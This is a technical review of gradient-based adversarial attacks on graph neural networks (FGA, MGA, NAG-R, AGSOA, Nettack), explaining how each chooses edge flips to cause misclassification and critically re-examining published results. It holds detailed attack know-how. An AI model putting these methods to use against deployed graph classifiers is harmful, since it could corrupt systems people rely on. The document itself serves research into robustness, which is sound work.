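If a new link has a weight a between 0 and 1, the score is (dm + ax)/(d + a), and its slope at a = 0 is (x − m)/d. The slope for an existing link is the same. The exact change in score has d + 1 in place of d for an addition and d − 1 for a deletion, so the gradient overestimates the effect of additions and underestimates the effect of deletions.

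This leads to a wrong choice most often for nodes with few links (small d), which are also the easiest to attack. With d = 3, deletion is the better flip whenever the deleted value is more than half as far from the average as the added one, but the gradient favors deletion only when the deleted value is farther from the average than the added one. With d = 101, the true threshold is 98% of the added value's distance, so the two rules almost always agree.

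All deletions at the target have the same divisor, so in this model the gradient always ranks them correctly. This may be why GradArgmax came so close to the best possible deletion.

The sign of the gradient is also always right in this model, but it can be wrong in a GCN, where a new edge reduces the weight of links at both ends. For example, suppose a target has d̃ = 3 and a score of 1 in one round of GCN mixing. According to the gradient, linking it to a node with d̃ = 2 and a value of 0.44 should raise the score by 0.013, but the link lowers it by 0.007. Zügner and colleagues also found wrong signs in their plots. The error in this example arises only because the flip has almost no effect either way, and FGA would rarely choose such a flip.

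*EvA* (2025), which proposes an evolutionary search instead of gradients, raises a second objection. Derivatives describe each flip on its own, but two flips that would each raise the loss can lower it when made together. FGA partly avoids this by recomputing the gradient after every flip. However, FGA and Nettack both choose one flip at a time, so they can miss pairs of flips that only work together.

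### Repairing the gradient

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, proposed a fix that keeps most of the gradient's speed. They illustrate the problem with the ReLU function, whose value rises by 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1. They take its gradient at 0 to be 0, so an attacker using only that gradient would expect no change. Instead, they use integrated gradients, a technique for explaining image classifiers that averages the derivative over many points along a path.

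If the path changes only one edge, the average slope gives the exact effect of the flip. In the example above, the slope for the added link is −1.5/(3 + a)², which goes from −0.167 at a = 0 to −0.094 at a = 1. Its average is −0.125, the true change. For the deleted link, the average is 0.2, which is also correct.

Following a separate path for each edge would be slow, so Wu and colleagues move the whole matrix at once. With m steps, the score for an edge is

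IG_ij ≈ (1/m) Σ_k ∂F/∂A_ij, evaluated at steps k = 1 to m along the path

where F is the probability of the predicted class. For deletions, the path runs between a graph with no edges and the real one. For additions, it runs between the real graph and one in which every node is linked to every other. The attacker deletes the edges that support the predicted class most and adds those that would weaken it most.

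This shared path makes the scores approximate again. In the example, the estimated effect of the deletion is 0.22, while the true effect is 0.20 and the plain gradient is 0.133. The scores for additions could be further off, since most of their path runs through graphs far denser than the real one.

Wu and colleagues checked the method only for deletions, on one target, by removing each nearby edge in turn and recording how the prediction changed. Removing most edges hardly changed it. The plain gradient gave almost all of the edges some importance, while integrated gradients with 20 steps closely matched the measured changes.

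They then attacked 100 random nodes in each of three graphs, using the same attack with plain and with integrated gradients. After the plain version, the retrained GCN still classified 4% of the nodes correctly on Cora, 6% on Citeseer and 4% on Pol.Blogs. After the integrated version, it classified 0%, 1% and 1% correctly, a consistent improvement of three to five nodes per graph. In a separate test on Cora, Nettack and a plain FGSM attack each failed on just one of 40 targets. Because every attack succeeded almost every time, these results show little about which is best.

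*Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) instead uses the gradient only to shortlist edges, then applies a correction to them called edge discrete sampling, which takes more computation.

### How well FGA performed

Chen and colleagues chose 20 random targets from each class and allowed up to 20 flips per target. They compared FGA with Nettack and with DICE, which deletes some of the target's links at random and adds random links to nodes of other classes. The table gives each method's attack success rate (ASR) after 20 flips and average number of modified links (AML) against a retrained GCN.

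| Attack | Pol.Blogs ASR / AML | Cora ASR / AML | Citeseer ASR / AML |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGA, unlimited | 87.87% / 8.42 | 100% / 2.54 | 100% / 3.52 |
| FGA, direct | 85.74% / 8.82 | 100% / 3.21 | 100% / 3.88 |
| FGA, indirect | 25.53% / 17.61 | 88.28% / 6.77 | 91.36% / 7.69 |
| Nettack | 82.97% / 11.89 | 92.87% / 6.09 | 87.50% / 6.88 |
| DICE | 50.27% / 11.85 | 54.95% / 9.13 | 70.37% / 9.87 |

Direct FGA is the fair comparison, because Nettack could change only the target's own edges here. On Cora, direct FGA needed about half as many flips as Nettack. Part of that gap exists because AML counts a failure as 20 flips. Nettack failed on about 7% of targets, which adds 1.4 to its average. On the targets where it succeeded, Nettack needed about 5.0 flips, still well above FGA's 3.2.

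On the two citation graphs, the indirect attack changed the class of about nine targets in ten without touching their own edges. It could make up to 20 flips, several times the number of links a typical paper has. It mostly failed on Pol.Blogs, which is much denser.

Chen and colleagues then ran the same altered graphs through five methods that learn node vectors (embeddings): DeepWalk, LINE, node2vec, GraRep and GraphGAN. FGA's flips transferred well, but its lead over Nettack shrank. On Cora, direct FGA needed an average of 6.0 flips across the five methods, and Nettack needed 7.2. On Citeseer, the averages were 6.3 and 6.7. On Pol.Blogs, Nettack needed slightly fewer flips than FGA, 10.5 against 10.7, but succeeded less often.

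FGA and Nettack differed most on hubs, the 40 nodes with the most links in each graph. Against a GCN on Pol.Blogs, direct FGA succeeded on 45% of hubs and Nettack on 10%, no better than DICE. On Cora's hubs the two attacks had similar success rates, 87.2% and 85.7%, though FGA needed two fewer flips on average.

Against node2vec, direct FGA succeeded on 45% of the Pol.Blogs hubs and unlimited FGA on only 32.5%, even though the unlimited attack can make every flip the direct one can, and others. Both versions choose the flips that look best against a GCN, and those may not be the best against node2vec.

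FGA was also much faster than Nettack on Cora, and both methods' running times rose in proportion to the number of flips. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Nettack's degree test, but that test takes constant time per flip. A more likely reason is that Nettack scores thousands of flips separately, while FGA computes all its derivatives in one pass.

The speed advantage may not hold on larger graphs. In Li and colleagues' timings on Pubmed, GradArgmax took 13.9 seconds per target to compute one gradient over all pairs of nodes, while Nettack took 39.5 seconds for the whole attack. A typical target received four or five flips, so GradArgmax would have been slower than Nettack if it had computed a new gradient for each one. A direct attack can save time by computing derivatives only for the target's row of the matrix. On Reddit, a graph of 233,000 posts, the full gradient did not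 fit in memory.

### Why did FGA beat Nettack?

Surprisingly, FGA's approximation beat Nettack's exact scores. Direct FGA was ahead at every budget from 1 to 20 flips, so the large budget cannot be the main reason. If anything, 20 flips make the difference harder to see on Cora and Citeseer, because almost every attack succeeds.

The degree test is a more plausible explanation, since FGA could make flips that Nettack had to reject. The best evidence comes from a side experiment on hiding nodes from community detection, which divides a graph into groups. One of the graphs recorded friendships among 62 dolphins. Averaged over five embedding methods, direct FGA succeeded on 98% of the dolphins, DICE on 67% and Nettack on 13%. DICE is largely random, so something must have gone badly wrong for Nettack to do so much worse.

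In such a small graph, a few flips noticeably change the degree distribution. If every dolphin had the average of five links, adding a third new link to one of them would push Λ over Nettack's threshold of 0.004. A similar estimate for a denser graph of 105 political books allows about seven new links, and Nettack succeeded on 86% of targets there. That fits the explanation, although Chen and colleagues did not run Nettack with the test switched off.

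By the same estimate, the test allows roughly a dozen new links for a typical paper in Cora, and deletions can make room for more. The test could therefore have blocked Nettack on targets that were hard to attack, but it is unlikely to explain why Nettack needed five flips on targets where FGA needed three.

FGA probably also benefited from the model it used. It chose its flips on a GCN with a ReLU, the same kind of model as the main victim, while Nettack used a linear model. FGA's lead was largest against the GCN and smaller against the other methods, as one would expect if matching the victim helped.

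Li and colleagues removed that difference by giving every attack the same linear surrogate. They attacked 1,000 random nodes per graph, allowed as many edge flips as the target had links, and retrained the victim models. The table shows the percentage of targets that a GCN still classified correctly. This version of GradArgmax can add edges as well as delete them.

| Attack | Citeseer | Cora |
|---|---|---|
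| None | 71.6 | 83.5 |
| GradArgmax | 13.2 | 32.6 |
| Nettack | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| SGA | 3.8 | 2.1 |

Like FGA, SGA recomputes its gradient after every flip. It did about as well as Nettack on Cora and slightly better on Citeseer. GradArgmax, which computes its gradient only once, did much worse on Cora. SGA also uses a different loss and the rescaled softmax, so recomputing may not explain the whole difference between SGA and GradArgmax. Still, an attack that uses a gradient can do as well as one that uses exact scores if the rest of the attack is well designed.

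These results also raise doubts about Chen and colleagues' comparison. Nettack left only 2.4% of the Cora targets correctly classified here, with a budget of about four flips for a typical paper. In Chen and colleagues' 2018 test, it had 20 flips and failed on 7% of targets. Some of the gap may be because Li and colleagues used only the largest connected component of Cora and chose their targets at random from all the test nodes instead of taking 20 from each class. But Nettack also seems to have performed unusually badly in the 2018 test. When Ngo and colleagues ran both attacks under one procedure in 2026, Nettack did better than FGA on homophilic graphs and worse on heterophilic ones.

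## What did MGA gain by adding momentum?

The Momentum Gradient Attack (MGA) differs from FGA only in how it ranks edge flips. FGA uses the latest gradient alone, whereas MGA uses a running total of all gradients so far, in which older ones count for less. Chen and colleagues, who also developed FGA, released MGA in 2020 and published a journal version in 2021. In their tests, MGA usually needed fewer flips than FGA, but other researchers later measured a much smaller advantage.

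### The local-optimum argument

The group argues for momentum because gradient attacks like FGA easily fall into a poor local optimum. In a structure attack, a local optimum is a graph that the attacker can't improve with any single permitted flip, although some combination of flips would improve it. Suppose that deleting either of two links alone would lower the target's loss, but deleting both would raise it. An attack like FGA would miss that pair. Chen and Zhou criticize FGA for the same reason and illustrate the problem with a schematic drawing of two search paths.

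An attack with a small budget may well run out of flips before it reaches a local optimum. It can still do badly, because a flip that looks best early on may turn out to be unnecessary. In the five-paper example used above for Nettack, the greedy loop took four flips where three would have been enough. Each flip raised the loss, so the attack was never at a local optimum.

The evolutionary search in *EvA* outperformed recent gradient attacks, which is some evidence that they miss better sets of flips. Momentum is a modest remedy, because it does not test combinations of flips. MGA's first flip is also always the same as FGA's, because there are no earlier gradients to add yet.

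### Momentum in attacks on images

Momentum is an old technique for speeding up gradient descent. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) applied it to attacks on image classifiers to address overfitting, in which an attacker who takes many small steps along the surrogate's gradient can end up exploiting quirks that other models do not share.

They attacked 1,000 images using one classifier, Inception v3, as the surrogate, then tested the altered images on another, Inception v4. The table shows the percentage of these images that each model misclassified.

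| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|
| One large step (FGSM) | 72.3 | 28.2 |
| Ten small steps | 100.0 | 22.8 |
| Ten small steps with momentum | 100.0 | 48.8 |

Without momentum, taking more steps made the attack stronger against the surrogate but weaker against the other model. Momentum removed this trade-off. It also made successive steps point in more similar directions, which Dong and colleagues think helped the attack get past small regions where only the surrogate makes mistakes.

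The analogy between image attacks and graph attacks is loose. Each step of an image attack changes every pixel slightly, and a later step can reverse the change. A graph attack can only flip whole edges, and it may flip just three or four.

### How MGA chooses a flip

Like FGA, MGA computes a new link gradient g(k) before each flip. It then updates the running total:

ĝ(k) = μ ĝ(k−1) + g(k) / ‖g(k)‖₁

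Here ‖g(k)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the new gradient's entries. Dividing by it puts every gradient on the same scale, which Dong and colleagues had found useful because gradients varied in size from step to step. The momentum factor μ sets how quickly the weight of old gradients shrinks. MGA uses 0.5, so the previous gradient has half the weight of the new one and the gradient before that has a quarter. With μ = 0, MGA makes the same choices as FGA. After updating the total, MGA applies FGA's selection rule to ĝ(k) instead of g(k).

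In a small example that leaves out the division, three flips are available. The attack makes flip p first because it has the largest gradient.

| Flip | First gradient | Second gradient | Second gradient plus half the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.50 | already made | already made |
| q | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| r | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

FGA makes r next, and an attack with momentum makes q.

The published rule adds the first gradient to the total without the division, so that gradient's influence depends on its size, which could matter a lot. If the absolute values of its entries add up to 20, it has ten times the weight of the new gradient at the second flip, and still slightly more weight at the fifth. In a short attack, MGA would then choose most of the flips from a ranking computed on the clean graph. If the absolute values add up to 0.1, the first gradient has little influence.

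### When old gradients help and when they mislead

Whether q is the better choice depends on why its gradient fell from 0.48 to 0.20. If flipping p already had most of the effect that flipping q would have, 0.20 is the right figure and momentum wastes a flip. But if the gradient fell because of a quirk of the surrogate on this graph, the earlier value is useful evidence.

*Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* gives the best argument for reusing gradients from earlier steps, and its untargeted attack also uses momentum. The researchers trained the same surrogate 500 times from different random starting weights and recorded the gradients of two edges. The gradient averaged about 0.007 for one edge and 0.004 for the other, and attacking the first did more damage. But the two ranges overlapped, so a single training run could rank the edges in the wrong order. Their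 attack retrains the surrogate before every flip, so adding up gradients from successive steps averages out some of this noise without extra computation.

MGA does not get that benefit because it trains its surrogate only once. If the weights favour the wrong edge, they are likely to favour it at every step, and adding up the gradients will not cancel the error. Momentum could still smooth out gradient changes caused by changes to the graph, for instance when an edge flip pushes one of the GCN's hidden values below zero and ReLU sets it to zero.

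Gradients also go out of date faster in a targeted attack. The same researchers point out that flipping one edge changes the gradient of another when the two share a node. Candidate edges in an untargeted attack are spread across the graph and seldom share a node, but in a direct attack they all include the target, so each flip changes the gradients of all the others.

The five-paper example shows how this can go wrong. At the third flip, the best move was to delete one of the target's original links, but the gradient favoured adding another link:

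| Candidate | Gradient before flip 1 | Before flip 2 | Before flip 3 | Total with μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a link to an outside paper | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Delete an original link | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The addition scores about 2.3 times as high as the deletion on the latest gradient, and about 3.1 times as high on the total with momentum. This ratio was higher in the older gradients than in the latest one, so including them makes the mistake worse whatever weights they have.

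Momentum adds up the same gradients that FGA uses, including their errors. *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) includes a proposition that choosing flips by gradient is not guaranteed to improve the attacker's objective. Its attack therefore uses a score for each flip instead of the gradient, an approach closer to Nettack's than to MGA's.

The best value of μ has to be found by experiment. On images, it was around 1.0, which gives all past gradients equal weight. Chen, Picek and colleagues (2023), in *Momentum Gradient-based Untargeted Attack on Hypergraph Neural Networks*, used momentum to choose which node features to change in a hypergraph, a graph whose edges can join more than two nodes. On a set of 3D models, momentum lowered the victim's accuracy by less than one percentage point, from 72.11% with μ = 0 to 71.21% with μ = 1 and 71.23% with μ = 1.4.

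### Results against FGA

The MGA experiments follow the design of the 2018 FGA tests, with the same budget of 20 flips. The targets are again random nodes and hubs, along with 40 "bridge" nodes, which lie on the largest number of shortest paths between other nodes. The table gives ASR and AML for unlimited attacks on a retrained GCN.

| Graph | Targets | FGA | MGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pol.Blogs | Random | 87.87% / 8.42 | 100% / 3.23 |
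| Pol.Blogs | Hubs | 50.00% / 14.78 | 57.50% / 14.25 |
| Pol.Blogs | Bridges | 62.16% / 14.65 | 63.16% / 13.71 |
| Cora | Random | 100% / 2.54 | 100% / 1.74 |
| Cora | Hubs | 88.90% / 6.48 | 96.88% / 4.88 |
| Cora | Bridges | 92.59% / 4.63 | 96.97% / 3.25 |
| Citeseer | Hubs | 100% / 5.11 | 100% / 1.94 |
| Citeseer | Bridges | 96.97% / 4.94 | 100% / 2.03 |

MGA did better than FGA in every row. The largest gain was on random Pol.Blogs targets, where MGA succeeded more often and also needed fewer flips. Even counting only the targets where it succeeded, FGA needed an average of about 6.8, more than twice as many as MGA. The MGA paper suggests that momentum helps more on Pol.Blogs because a denser graph offers more possible attacks.

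The results for hubs on the same graph do not fit that explanation well. MGA succeeded on three more of the 40 hubs than FGA did, and its successful attacks needed slightly more flips on average (about 10.0 against 9.6). The Citeseer average for hubs, 1.94 flips, is also strange because it is very low for the best-connected nodes in a graph.

Momentum gave mixed results in indirect attacks. On random Cora targets, indirect MGA succeeded against the GCN 84.38% of the time, compared with 88.28% for FGA. On Citeseer, MGA averaged 87.02% and FGA 95.68% over the GCN and three embedding methods. On bridge nodes, however, indirect MGA did better than FGA, with 78.57% against 55.56% on Cora and 93.75% against 66.67% on Citeseer. It is unclear why momentum would lower the success rate on random targets but raise it on bridge nodes.

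MGA's flips usually transferred better too. On Citeseer, the unlimited attack needed an average of 4.48 flips across the same four methods, compared with 5.18 for FGA. One exception was DeepWalk on the Pol.Blogs hubs, where unlimited MGA succeeded less often than FGA. Better transfer does not prove momentum reduces overfitting, because an attack that does more damage to the surrogate will often do more damage to other models. In the image experiments, by contrast, the attack without momentum already fooled the surrogate every time, so the improvement had to come from transfer.

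The group also tested attacks in which the attacker sees only part of Pol.Blogs. They hid 20%, 50% or 80% of the links and attacked nodes with more links than average. MGA still outperformed FGA, and neither attack weakened much as more links were hidden. Oddly, both worked better when the target's own links could be missing than when the attacker could see all of them, possibly because the victim model used the same incomplete graph, which would leave the target with fewer real neighbours to outweigh the false ones.

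Finally, the group found that MGA and FGA rarely deleted links and mostly brought the target closer to nodes of other classes. Both attacks did better than Nettack, which also moved the target away from its own class, so the group concluded that getting closer to other classes matters more than moving away from its own. But gradients underestimate the effect of deletions, so these attacks would rarely delete links even when doing so would work better.

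### Was it a fair comparison?

The FGA figures in the MGA tables are identical to those Chen and colleagues published in 2018. The group therefore seems to have compared new MGA runs with old FGA runs, possibly with different trained models and targets.

The success rates for direct attacks on Cora's hubs also suggest that FGA and MGA were tested on different sets of nodes. If each rate comes from a single run with at most 40 targets, FGA's 87.18% must be 34 out of 39, and MGA's 92.86% must be 26 out of 28 or 13 out of 14. The hub group excluded nodes that the model might misclassify even without an attack, so a different trained model could change which hubs were included.

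Some of the community-detection tests needed new FGA results because they used label propagation and Louvain, two algorithms that were not in the 2018 paper. On the graph of political books, unlimited MGA needed 5.24 flips against label propagation and FGA needed 5.94. Against Louvain, MGA needed 5.86 and FGA 5.91. On the dolphin graph, MGA was slightly ahead against label propagation and slightly behind against Louvain. These gains are far smaller than the one on Pol.Blogs. The indirect attack on the political books is the exception. Against label propagation, MGA succeeded 60.53% of the time and FGA succeeded 24.35% of the time.

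The tables also contain errors. The printed average for indirect MGA on random Cora targets is 77.75%, but the rows above it average about 84.9%. For Cora's hubs, the printed average is 58.28%, but the rows average 51.1%. In the dolphin results, the row for average flip counts repeats the success rates. These errors don't affect the individual results in the table above, but they are a reason to use the rows instead of the averages.

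Chen and Zhou's later comparison is more useful, because they had no stake in either method and ran both as baselines for AGSOA. The table shows the misclassification rates they reported, as percentages, with FGA first and MGA second. SGC is a GCN without the ReLU, and ChebNet is an older graph network that uses a different formula to mix information between nodes.

| Victim | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer |
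|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 58.1 / 63.8 | 66.6 / 67.6 | 67.4 / 68.5 |
| SGC | 59.8 / 60.7 | 67.4 / 68.1 | 66.4 / 67.5 |
| ChebNet | 57.2 / 57.9 | 65.2 / 66.3 | 65.8 / 67.1 |

MGA was ahead in all nine comparisons, but in eight of them by only 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points. The exception was the GCN on Cora, where it led by 5.7 points. Each figure is an average of ten runs, and Chen and Zhou do not report how much the runs varied, so any one of the small differences could be chance. Nine results in the same direction are more convincing, although they come from only three graphs. Momentum probably helps, but by much less than the original Pol.Blogs result suggests.

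## How do NAG and NAG-R work, and what followed them?

MGA computes each new gradient on the current graph and adds it to a running total. NAG also keeps a running total, but it first shifts the graph slightly in the direction of that total and computes the new gradient there. NAG-R adds a rewiring step that leaves the graph's total degree (the sum of all nodes' link counts) unchanged. Zhao and colleagues published the method in December 2023. In 2024, Chen and Zhou's AGSOA replaced both the gradient calculation and the rewiring step. It averages all the gradients so far, then adjusts the target's edges according to node similarity.

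### The Nesterov step

NAG stands for Nesterov accelerated gradient, a standard technique in optimisation. With ordinary momentum, each step combines the gradient at the current point with a direction built up over earlier steps. Part of the step is therefore settled before the new gradient is known. Nesterov's rule makes that part of the move first:

1. Move provisionally along the accumulated direction.
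2. Compute the gradient at this look-ahead point.
3. Return to the starting point, add the new gradient to the accumulated direction, and take the real step.

Suppose someone wants to maximise 4x − x², which peaks at x = 2. They are at x = 1.5 with an accumulated direction of 2, a momentum factor μ of 0.5 and a step size of 0.5.

| Rule | Gradient computed at | Gradient | New direction | New x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
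| Momentum | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Nesterov | 2.0 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |

In this example, momentum overshoots the peak and ends no higher than it started, while Nesterov's rule lands on the peak. With other numbers, Nesterov's rule may not land exactly on the peak, but the look-ahead generally slows the search as it nears one.

*Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019) brought the rule to attacks on image classifiers. The paper treats making an adversarial image as an optimisation problem, much like training a network, with pixels in place of weights. Fooling models that the attacker has never seen then corresponds to doing well on new data, so a better optimiser might also produce attacks that transfer better. If g(k) is the accumulated direction after k steps, J is the classifier's loss and η is the step size, the attack is

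x_look = x(k) + η μ g(k)

g(k+1) = μ g(k) + ∇J(x_look) / ‖∇J(x_look)‖₁

x(k+1) = x(k) + η sign(g(k+1))

After each step, the attacker clips the image to keep it close to the original. Without the look-ahead, this method is the momentum attack that inspired MGA. For the same number of steps, the look-ahead version fooled unseen models more often than the momentum attack did.

### From pixels to edges

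The most direct translation to a graph replaces the image with the adjacency matrix:

A_look = A + η μ ĝ(k−1)

ĝ(k) = μ ĝ(k−1) + g_look / ‖g_look‖₁

Here g_look is the link gradient at A_look. The attacker then applies FGA's selection rule to ĝ(k) and flips one edge in the real graph.

At the look-ahead point, the adjacency matrix has fractional entries, such as 0.02 for a missing edge or 0.98 for an existing one. A GCN can still process this matrix by treating the entries as link strengths, so the gradient exists. But the accumulated direction can push a missing edge below 0 or an existing one above 1. Negative links have no meaning in a citation graph, and enough of them would make a node's d̃ negative, leaving the square root in Â undefined. An attacker would have to clip these values or keep the look-ahead very short.

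In principle, computing the gradient part of the way through a flip could fix the error described above for FGA. In that section's averaging example, the gradient wrongly favoured adding a link over deleting one. The gradient halfway through each flip is much closer to the truth:

| Flip | Fall predicted on the current graph | Fall predicted halfway through the flip | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
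| Delete the neighbour with 1.0 | 0.133 | 0.192 | 0.200 |
| Add the node with 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.122 | 0.125 |

The edge discrete sampling in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* uses this idea, approximating how the gradient varies between 0 and 1.

Nesterov's rule moves every edge at once, usually by a small amount, rather than moving one edge halfway. If the attacker normalises each gradient as in the image attack and sets μ to 0.5, the absolute values in ĝ always add up to less than 2. With η = 1, the look-ahead therefore changes the entries of A by less than 1 in total. One real flip changes two entries by 1 each, so the look-ahead amounts to less than half a flip, spread over thousands of possible edges. The gradient at the look-ahead point will usually be close to the gradient on the current graph.

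A longer look-ahead causes a different problem. If each of 1,000 unrelated papers gets a link of strength 0.01 to the target, the target in effect gains ten new neighbours. The gradient is then computed for a target with many weak links to unrelated papers, although the attacker is about to add only one link. In an image attack, by contrast, the real step changes nearly every pixel, so the look-ahead point is a reasonable estimate of where that step will lead.

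The best argument for the look-ahead on graphs is that flips interact, and an experiment in *EvA* suggests that this is not rare. A gradient computed with other promising flips partly in place can pick up some of these interactions. But the look-ahead can't help with the first flip, because no direction has accumulated yet.

Computing the gradient also requires full access to a model, which seems to conflict with "black-box" in the title of the paper by Zhao and colleagues. In the image-attack paper, the term refers to a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes gradients on a surrogate model they control and uses the result against a model whose internals they cannot see. It probably means the same for NAG-R. If the attacker trains the surrogate on the graph's known labels, the attack would be gray-box under the definitions in the survey by Jin and colleagues.

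### Rewiring

Rewiring was used as an attack before NAG-R. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring*, defined it as an operation on three nodes. The attacker deletes the edge between the first node and the second, then connects the first node to a third, which must be two edges away from it. The graph and the first node each keep the same number of edges, while the second node loses one and the third gains one.

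Ma and colleagues argue that this is harder to notice than simply adding or deleting edges. Their argument uses the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian D − A, where D is the diagonal matrix of link counts. These eigenvalues reflect large-scale properties such as how well connected the graph is. To a first approximation, one rewiring changes an eigenvalue by

(2x₁ − x₂ − x₃)(x₂ − x₃)

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the entries of the matching eigenvector at the three nodes. For the smallest eigenvalues, nearby nodes have similar entries, so choosing a third node close to the first keeps the change small.

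That work concerned a different task, assigning a class to a whole graph, and used reinforcement learning instead of gradients. Its attacker was also more restricted, seeing only the victim model's predicted labels. The two-link rule would make less sense for an attack on a single node. On a homophilic graph, nodes two links away often share the target's class, so linking to them does little damage.

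Besides helping to hide the attack, rewiring at the target may make a gradient attack more accurate, whether or not the attacker uses Nesterov's rule. In the averaging example, the gradient is wrong because adding or deleting a link changes how many values are averaged. Replacing one neighbour with another keeps that number the same. If the attacker swaps the neighbour with 1.0 for the node with 0.1, the gradient predicts a fall of 0.133 + 0.167 = 0.300, and the score falls by exactly that much, from 0.6 to 0.3. In a GCN, the match would be only approximate, because the link counts of the other two nodes change.

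### AGSOA's average gradient

Chen and Zhou argue that attacks like MGA and NAG still miss good solutions because they rely on momentum from the previous step. Their alternative, borrowed from work on image attacks, is to average the gradients from every step so far:

B̄(t) = [ B(0) + B(1) + … + B(t) ] / (t + 1)

B(t) is the link gradient at step t. AGSOA then flips the permitted edge with the largest absolute value.

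This is closer to MGA than it sounds. MGA's running total also contains every earlier gradient. Dividing by t + 1 does not affect which edge comes first, so averaging the gradients gives the same ranking as adding them up. Leaving aside MGA's normalisation, the methods differ only in how much weight they give to older gradients. At the fourth flip, the weights are:

| Attack | First gradient | Second | Third | Fourth (current) |
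|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| MGA, μ = 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AGSOA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

AGSOA's average is therefore momentum with μ = 1. Equal weights smooth out more noise but also keep more outdated information. In the five-paper example, the best third flip was a deletion, but the gradient was 2.3 times as large for an addition. MGA's total raised that ratio to 3.1, and equal weights raise it to 4.2 (1.93 for the addition and 0.46 for the deletion).

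After averaging, AGSOA applies another update:

B̄(t+1) = μ B̄(t) + B̄(t) / ‖B̄(t)‖₁

This resembles MGA's rule, except that both terms contain the same matrix, so the right-hand side is B̄(t) multiplied by the positive number μ + 1/‖B̄(t)‖₁. The update scales every entry equally and therefore cannot change which edge AGSOA chooses.

Yet Chen and Zhou report that μ affects the results. On Cora-ML, the misclassification rate was 78.9% with μ = 0.4, 81.3% with μ = 0.6 and 82.1% with μ = 0.8. Another formula in the paper may explain this. It adds μB̄ to the adjacency matrix, which resembles Nesterov's look-ahead, and μ could matter if the code computes the gradient at that point. AGSOA would then be a version of NAG with different weights on old gradients. But the published gradient formula uses the altered graph without μB̄. If the code does the same, the differences must come from chance or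 from something the paper does not describe.

AGSOA's choice of loss is also puzzling. FGA uses only the target node's loss, whereas AGSOA's formulas use the training loss, summed over all labelled nodes, and pick the largest entry anywhere in the graph. Taken literally, this part of AGSOA is a global attack, in which the choice of target plays no role. But the formulas may not match the code, because the one for the training loss takes the logarithm of a predicted class label instead of a probability, which can't be what the researchers computed.

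### How AGSOA adjusts the target's edges

The averaging module has no limit on the number of flips, apart from a fixed number of steps that Chen and Zhou do not report. They rely on a second module to keep the attack inconspicuous. For each target, it works as follows:

1. Measure how much each node's features differ from the target's.
2. Compute a second score, called homogeneity, which compares the target's features with the other node's features divided by √(d_i d_target), where d_i and d_target are the two nodes' link counts.
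3. Take the K most similar nodes on each measure and keep those that appear on both lists.
4. Delete the link to each of these nodes if it has one to the target, and add a link if it does not.
5. Repeat until the graph's total degree is close enough to its original value.

The two measures may not be very different. If the homogeneity score is a cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a feature vector, dividing by the link counts has no effect.

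The stated aim is to make the target unlike its neighbours. Deleting links to similar papers serves that aim, but adding such links works against it. On a homophilic graph, those papers probably share the target's class, so the new links should help the GCN classify it correctly. They may make the altered graph look more natural, which is a different aim. Nettack, by contrast, tends to link its targets to papers with unlike features.

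The degree limit is also odd. By default, the total degree may change by up to 20% of the target's link count, which is 0.8 for a typical Cora paper with four links. Adding one edge changes the total degree by 2, so the attack must balance every addition with a deletion. In practice, this is close to NAG-R's rule that the total degree must not change.

The paper also states a conventional budget, which limits the number of changed entries in the adjacency matrix to twice that value, or 1.6 for the same node. Adding or removing one link changes two entries, so this budget would allow no attack on a node with four links. The experiments presumably used only the degree limit.

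### How well AGSOA performed

The table shows the percentage of targets that a GCN misclassified after each attack, averaged over ten runs. Unlike the other attacks, TUA connects a few fake nodes to the targets. The comparison does not include Nettack.

| Attack | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradArgmax | 59.6 | 64.2 | 60.2 |
| FGA | 58.1 | 66.6 | 67.4 |
| MGA | 63.8 | 67.6 | 68.5 |
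| TUA | 78.4 | 79.3 | 70.2 |
| NAG-R | 76.5 | 75.2 | 71.8 |
| AGSOA | 81.3 | 83.6 | 73.5 |

AGSOA also came first against the other two victim models:

| Attack | SGC: Cora / Cora-ML / Citeseer | ChebNet: Cora / Cora-ML / Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| TUA | 76.1 / 78.9 / 71.2 | 75.1 / 78.2 / 71.8 |
| NAG-R | 73.4 / 78.6 / 71.2 | 73.5 / 78.6 / 70.2 |
| AGSOA | 81.8 / 82.4 / 74.5 | 80.4 / 82.9 / 72.8 |

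Against a GCN on Cora, NAG-R outperforms MGA by 12.7 percentage points, the biggest jump on that dataset. On Citeseer, the gap is only 3.3 points. These gains can't be attributed to Nesterov's rule alone, because NAG-R also includes rewiring.

The budgets may not have been equal either, and NAG-R may simply have made more changes than its rivals. Rewiring uses none of a budget based on total degree, whereas FGA and MGA mostly add links, and every addition not matched by a removal counts against the budget. FGA clearly made some flips, but Chen and Zhou do not say how many they allowed each rival.

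AGSOA's lead is smaller than the text of the paper suggests. The text puts AGSOA 7% ahead of TUA and 11% ahead of NAG-R on Cora, but the table shows gaps of 2.9 and 4.8 points, or relative increases of 3.7% and 6.3%. In a passage about SGC on Cora, the figures for TUA, NAG-R and AGSOA come from the Cora-ML column. The abstract reports an improvement of 2% to 8% over other leading attacks, which roughly matches AGSOA's lead of 1.7 to 8.4 points over NAG-R across the nine comparisons. AGSOA's lead over the best rival in each comparison ranges from 1.0 to 5.7 points.

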